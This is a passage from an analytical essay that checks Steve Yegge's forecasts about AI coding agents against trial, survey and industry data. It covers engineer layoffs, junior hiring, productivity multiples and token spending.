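Yegge based his forecast of layoffs on a different mechanism, the cost of running AI agents. Model makers bill by the token, a small unit of text, and agents use enormous numbers of tokens. In March 2025 he argued that companies had not budgeted for this, and that those unable to find the money elsewhere would have to make "painful cuts". He hinted heavily that the cuts would fall on engineers.

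By February 2026, Yegge was predicting that big companies would lose around half their engineers. He told Orosz that every company must lose some share of its engineers to pay for the others' AI, and that this share averaged about 50 percent. He said the cuts would be far bigger than the layoffs during and after the pandemic.

The figure follows if a company's budget is fixed and each engineer spends as much on tokens as she earns. Each engineer then costs twice as much, so the company can afford half as many. If tokens cost only a tenth of a salary, the company has to lose about 9 percent of its engineers, or none if it can raise its budget or cut something else.

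Yegge also gave an explanation for job losses that did not involve money. In *The brute squad*, which Sourcegraph published in June 2025, he reported that at least two companies were thinking of firing up to 60 percent of their engineers "simply because they wouldn't switch" to coding agents. He took this as a sign that his March warning was coming true. The companies are anonymous, he heard the story second-hand, and they were only considering the dismissals. In the February interview he combined the two explanations, saying that half of engineers did not want to prompt anyway and were ready to quit.

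Companies have blamed AI for layoffs. Yegge told Orosz he was angry with Amazon for dismissing 16,000 people and blaming AI when it had no AI strategy. The complaint is fair, but by his own account, AI did not take over the work of the people dismissed in the best-known case he mentions. Amazon may still have cut those jobs to save money for AI, but the interview doesn't establish whether it did.

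There is much less evidence that AI caused such cuts. In March 2025 New York added a checkbox for AI to the notices that employers must file before large layoffs. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Willison quotes in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, report that more than 160 companies filed notices in the first full year and none ticked the box. Employers may have reasons to leave it empty, and one that cut staff to afford AI might think it did not apply. But a company eager to impress investors with its use of AI would also have good reason to tick it.

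The payroll data are also hard to reconcile with mass dismissals. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that people have been leaving their jobs at a lower rate since 2022, across age groups and levels of exposure to AI, though their sample leans towards larger firms. They also cite one study with suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed college-educated workers in California. Yegge set no date for when half of engineers would lose their jobs, so his forecast is not yet wrong, but there was little sign of it coming true by mid-2026.

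One reason may be that agents create work for the people who remain. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found that across 718 firms, coding agents slowed code review and increased the share of changes that needed revision. A company that fired half its engineers would have fewer people to review code.

### Who will train the seniors?

Willison (2024) recommended *Generative AI Is Not Going To Build Your Engineering Team For You*, an essay by the engineer Charity Majors that came out shortly before Yegge's warning to juniors. Majors calls software "an apprenticeship industry". People learn it mostly on the job, so companies that want seniors later must hire juniors now. Yegge doesn't dispute this, and he too thinks the path from junior to senior is damaged. But Majors describes what companies should do, while Yegge describes what he expects them to do. A company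 can save money by letting others train its future seniors, as long as most companies don't try the same thing.

Large South Korean companies used to recruit new software engineers in yearly cohorts. According to *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026), the country's leading technology companies have stopped open junior recruitment and now look for experienced engineers. Entry-level positions made up only 4.4 percent of IT job postings.

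Kent Beck, who created the development method called extreme programming, is more hopeful. He argues that juniors learn faster with AI, which should make them a better investment. Experiments that Hosseini and Lichtinger review give this some support, since AI raised the output of less experienced workers the most. That result also counts against Yegge's picture of the bad cook. But employers do not seem to be acting on Beck's argument yet. If juniors were growing into senior work, advertisements for junior jobs should have started to include some senior tasks, and Hosseini and Lichtinger found no measurable shift of that kind.

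The web developer Chris Coyier argues that what senior programmers know will keep its value, which is a good answer to Yegge's March 2025 essay. The payroll data support his view so far. Employment of experienced workers grew faster in occupations that depend on knowledge gained through practice, even among occupations with similar shares of graduates.

Yegge said in Las Vegas that after his first essay on juniors, parents of new computer science graduates called to accuse him of "poisoning the well". Two years later, the Associated Press found computer science graduates concentrating on AI skills, which is roughly what he had told juniors to do.

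In a European survey, 82 percent of IT professionals still thought learning to code was worthwhile (Salivio, 2026, *AI use rises as developers still value coding skills*).

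## Have companies become as productive as he predicted?

Yegge expected companies to pay for so many tokens because he thought AI would multiply what each programmer produced. His figures range from 1.3 to 100 times, and one of his rules implies 625 times.

### Five times, and five times again

Yegge worked out the first figure in his 2023 essay for Sourcegraph. He reasoned that if a model drafts code that is 80 percent right, the programmer does only the remaining fifth of the work, which makes her five times as productive. This calculation leaves out the time she spends writing the request, reading the draft and finding the errors. If a job takes ten hours by hand, fixing the faulty fifth would take two hours. If prompting, reading and testing take another three, she finishes in five hours and is twice as fast. The fixes could also take longer than two hours, because the faulty fifth may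 be the hardest part of the job.

By December 2024, customers and partners of Sourcegraph had shared their internal studies of coding assistants. Yegge concluded that chat-oriented programming made engineers at least 30 percent more productive "across the board", even those who grumbled and thought it slowed them down. He wrote that the gain could reach ten or twenty times in some situations. He didn't name the companies or explain how they had measured productivity.

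In March 2025 Yegge wrote that each wave of tools, starting with chat, was "conservatively" about five times as productive as the one before. By that rule, chat is 5 times as productive as hand coding, a single agent 25 times, a cluster 125 times and a fleet 625 times. But his rule that one agent is worth one junior developer implies far smaller gains, and in the same essay he thought a programmer supervising two agents would easily double her output. The two rules seem incompatible. He also forecast that developers would gradually become about five times as productive by the fourth quarter of 2025, when he expected them to be running clusters. This forecast is the one to test because it has a date, and it roughly fits the rule about junior developers if each programmer runs about five agents.

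Three months later, in *The brute squad*, written for Sourcegraph, he reported that programmers using agents were submitting ten times as many pull requests as their colleagues. He conceded that reviewers rejected more of them, and that he had no data to support the assumption that using more tokens makes a company more productive. In February 2026 he told Orosz that an engineer working at full speed with AI might manage only three productive hours a day and still be a hundred times as productive as without it.

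### What the trials found

METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, was running a randomised trial while Yegge was writing his March and June essays. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The 16 experienced developers in the trial listed 246 real tasks on projects they already worked on, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI for each one. Most used the editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude models. The tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, although the developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent and afterwards believed it had saved them 20 percent.

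The confidence interval for the extra time runs from 2 to 39 percent, so the true slowdown could have been slight. The developers misjudged their own speed, but Yegge had reported the opposite mistake, saying that engineers felt slower when they were really faster.

These developers were unusually hard to help. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, the projects had strict standards, and fewer than half had used Cursor before. Yegge himself had written in December 2024 that chat might not make people much faster at things they already did well. But he had promised everyone a gain of at least 30 percent, which this group did not get.

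METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, warned that the trial's results were unreliable. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18 percent less time (confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more) and the new ones 4 percent less (from 15 percent less to 9 percent more), so neither result rules out a slowdown. Working five times as fast would mean taking 80 percent less time.

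The true gain was probably higher than these figures. Many developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants withheld some tasks. One told METR (2026) that he avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. If his estimates were right, the trial left out tasks that AI would have sped up tenfold. Developers who ran several agents at once also struggled to report how long each task had taken.

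A later reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), tried to correct for the missing tasks and developers. Using assumptions chosen to favour AI, it estimated a speedup of about 20 percent. No correction can be certain about tasks that nobody submitted, but the missing gains would have to be enormous to bring the average near five times.

Developers' own estimates are higher. METR (2026) surveyed 349 engineers, researchers, academics and founders between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Because people also use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive dashboard their project hardly needs, METR asked how much more valuable their work had become. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Seven people claimed a gain in value of ten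 times or more on at least two of the questions. METR was able to check public work by two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating.

Few of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may be keener on AI than most. Even so, several months after the date Yegge gave, the typical respondent did not claim to be five times as fast.

Newer models have probably raised the gains since then. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains AI models. Those using Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with the older Opus 4.6. Changing only the model made them 1.8 times as fast, though on a single task where progress is easy to measure. The study was a pilot and did not include anyone working without AI.

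### From code to finished software

Programmers can finish tasks faster without their company releasing more software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers as they adopted code completion, then agents that work alongside them, then agents that work on their own. It compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The table shows the combined effect of all three kinds of tool.

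| What they measured | Multiple of the level without the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Yegge's prediction of five times was too low for lines of code but too high for every other measure in the table, most of all for releases, the versions of a program that users can install. The figure for pull requests is also far below the tenfold difference he reported in June 2025, perhaps because he was hearing about the most enthusiastic people at each company.

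Developers chose when to adopt these tools, and some may have done so just as they were starting a busy project. The researchers tried to rule this out by running the same analysis on coding tools without AI. Their data also cover mostly public projects, and much commercial software is never made public.

Chen and Stratton studied software made inside companies. After a firm adopted agents, its engineers wrote 30 percent more code and submitted 23 percent more pull requests. The number of work items they completed did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12 percent. Chen and Stratton looked for signs that engineers were completing fewer but larger items and found none. These figures are averages for whole firms, including engineers who hardly used the tools, and the data end in March 2026.

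Earlier studies found a similar gap. According to *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*, the analytics company Faros AI found in June 2025 that teams with high AI adoption merged 98 percent more pull requests but completed only 21 percent more tasks. Their reviews took 91 percent longer, and company-wide measures of delivery stayed flat.

The same article covers reports from DORA, a long-running research programme on how companies deliver software, which Gene Kim helped found. In 2024 DORA found that a rise of 25 percentage points in AI adoption was associated with 1.5 percent lower throughput (how much software teams deliver) and 7.2 percent lower stability. A year later it found that AI was associated with higher throughput, but still with more instability. The effect on delivery may be improving, although neither report proves that AI caused the differences.

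### Why faster coding may not speed up a company

Bain, a consultancy, estimates that writing and testing code takes 25 to 35 percent of the time needed to develop software. Suppose the online shop's gift cards take ten weeks from the first meeting to launch, and writing and testing the code takes three of those weeks. If AI makes that work five times as fast, it takes 0.6 weeks and the whole project takes 7.6 weeks, which is 1.32 times as fast as before. Even if the coding and testing took no time, the project would still take seven weeks, which is 1.43 times as fast as before.

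The gain is smaller if the extra code slows other steps. If review originally took two of the ten weeks and then took 91 percent longer, as it did at Faros's customers, the project would take about 9.4 weeks and most of the gain would disappear.

This calculation is too pessimistic in two ways. Agents can also help with reviewing and working out requirements, and a team can start its next project while the first waits for approval. But the second project will need reviewers too, and if reviewers are holding up the first, starting more projects only adds to the work waiting for review.

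In June 2025 Yegge predicted that once coding stopped being the bottleneck, other bottlenecks would appear, as in manufacturing, and that companies that found them early could fix them early. By February 2026 he was pessimistic about large companies. Orosz asked him why, if engineers were so much more efficient, there wasn't more and better software. Yegge replied that big companies can't absorb what their most productive engineers make, so those engineers get frustrated and quit. He called them "big, dead companies" that don't know it yet, and expected new products to come from small groups instead.

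This is a retreat from March 2025, when he told executives that AI would soon let their engineering departments go as fast as they wanted. The new forecast has no date, so nobody can call it wrong yet. App stores provide some evidence about small groups, because many of them sell there. Demirer and colleagues looked at four marketplaces and found that new apps had multiplied since mid-2025, especially in Apple's App Store and Google's store for Chrome extensions. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four, and a growing share of new apps had hardly any users. Some of these may be poor products, and others may need more time to be noticed.

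Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan offer a less dramatic explanation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed at which its effects arrive will depend more on changes in people and organisations. If they are right, large companies may be slow to change rather than dead. The measurements so far fit both views. Distinguishing between them would require evidence on whether companies that reorganise their reviewing and planning start to deliver much more.

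Yegge's largest productivity forecast, also from March 2025, was that AI might raise national output by "100% or more", and he gave no date for this either. A February 2026 survey of nearly 6,000 executives, cited in the article on productivity, found that over 80 percent saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity in the past three years. They expected a gain of 1.4 percent over the next three. Most of these firms presumably do not make software, but a doubling of national output would have to include them.

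### Forty-five times the code

The most striking figure in Yegge's favour comes from Anthropic. According to Infobae's October 2026 account of the company's securities filing, the code contributed per engineer per day in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the company's core business plan as using AI to build better AI, and notes its claim that rivals will win if it fails, so investors will want to see such a figure.

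How much more work does that code represent? Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to answer this for an earlier figure. In the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa used a standard formula from economics in which output depends on both code and everything else a researcher does:

output = code^*b* × other work^(1 − *b*)

Here *b* is the share of time that researchers used to spend coding. If they spent half their time coding, and do no more of the other work than before, eight times the code gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output. Kwa's best estimate is 2.5 times, and he notes that some of his colleagues disagree.

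Kwa also gives an argument against the strictest form of the bottleneck calculation, which assumes that code is useful only in fixed proportion to other work. Under that assumption, researchers who spent half their time coding could double everything they did if coding became instant, but they would have no use for more than twice as much code. Anthropic's staff wrote eight times as much, so either they found good uses for the extra code or much of it is worth little.

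Kwa thinks both happened. AI may take more lines to do the same job, and people at METR now build things they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a diagram of all the dependencies in a project. If AI code is 1.83 times as wordy, a figure he calls sketchy, the eightfold increase in code falls to 4.4-fold and the gain in output to about twofold. Demirer and colleagues are more pessimistic about extra code, estimating that it replaces human effort at the later stages far less easily than Kwa's formula assumes.

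The formula gives √45 for the new figure, or about 6.7 times the output. That would exceed Yegge's forecast, though later than he predicted. The estimate is probably too high. The two figures use different baselines and may count code differently, but a jump from eight to 45 within a quarter makes it harder to believe that each line is worth as much as before.

The speed at which Anthropic's models improve is a more direct measure of what its engineers achieve. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal records, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the company's models are improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, with estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR tentatively attributes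 about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI. A doubling is still far short of 45, although it may understate the gain per engineer, because progress in AI also depends on computing power.

Revenue is a poor measure of productivity here. Anthropic's revenue rose 14-fold, from 1.16 billion dollars in the first half of 2025 to 16.3 billion a year later, according to *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026). The increase mainly reflects how much other companies want to buy Claude, and we could learn little from it about an engineer's output even if the code had not grown.

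### The token bill

Yegge's budget forecast was more specific than most of his predictions. At his March 2025 price of 10 to 12 dollars an hour per agent, a developer running five agents would spend about 50 dollars an hour, or roughly 100,000 dollars a year. Allowing for a gradual start, he told companies to budget about 50,000 dollars per developer for the first year. He expected that developers with fleets of agents would each be able to spend thousands of dollars a day. This is consistent with his prices, since 100 agents at 10 dollars an hour cost 8,000 dollars in an eight-hour day.

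In June 2025 he reported that some companies were content to spend $100 to $300 per developer per day. Over 250 working days that is $25,000 to $75,000 a year, and his forecast falls in the middle of that range. But he had picked out these companies as doing well with AI. The following February he told Orosz that engineers were "all starting to spend their own salaries on tokens".

Anthropic's revenue shows that spending 50,000 dollars a year per developer can't have been typical. At that rate, its 16.3 billion dollars of revenue in the first half of 2026 could have come from at most about 650,000 developers. JetBrains found that 18 percent of professional developers were using Claude Code in January, which must be well over a million people. Some may have spent 50,000 dollars or more, but the average was far lower. Yegge's price per agent may have been about right for early 2025. His estimate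 assumed that developers would keep five agents busy, but most of those who used agents still worked with one.

Companies spend much less on AI for other office workers. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, reports that employers pay less than 75 dollars a month on average for each business user of Claude who does not code. The filing also lists 11,900 customers that spend more than 100,000 dollars, but at Yegge's rate 100,000 dollars would cover only two developers for a year.

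As Rijo's title indicates, the price of a given task has been falling. Yegge expected this and argued that companies would respond by using more AI, since their lists of unfixed bugs are practically endless. Anthropic's revenue shows total spending rising steeply, but not how much of the rise came from existing customers using more and how much from new ones.

The median programmer in METR's survey said they would give up 29 percent of a month's salary to keep the tools for that month. For someone earning 170,000 dollars a year, that rate comes to about 49,000 dollars a year, close to Yegge's budget. METR considers this weak evidence because the question was hypothetical and the answers varied widely.

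In June 2025, Yegge advised treating spending on tokens as a sign of health, an idea he credited to Matt Beane, and suggested "Burn Baby Burn" as a motto. Amp, the coding agent that Sourcegraph had just launched, had leaderboards to encourage friendly competition between colleagues. Ranking programmers by token use may only increase token use, because a programmer can use many tokens on code that nobody needs.
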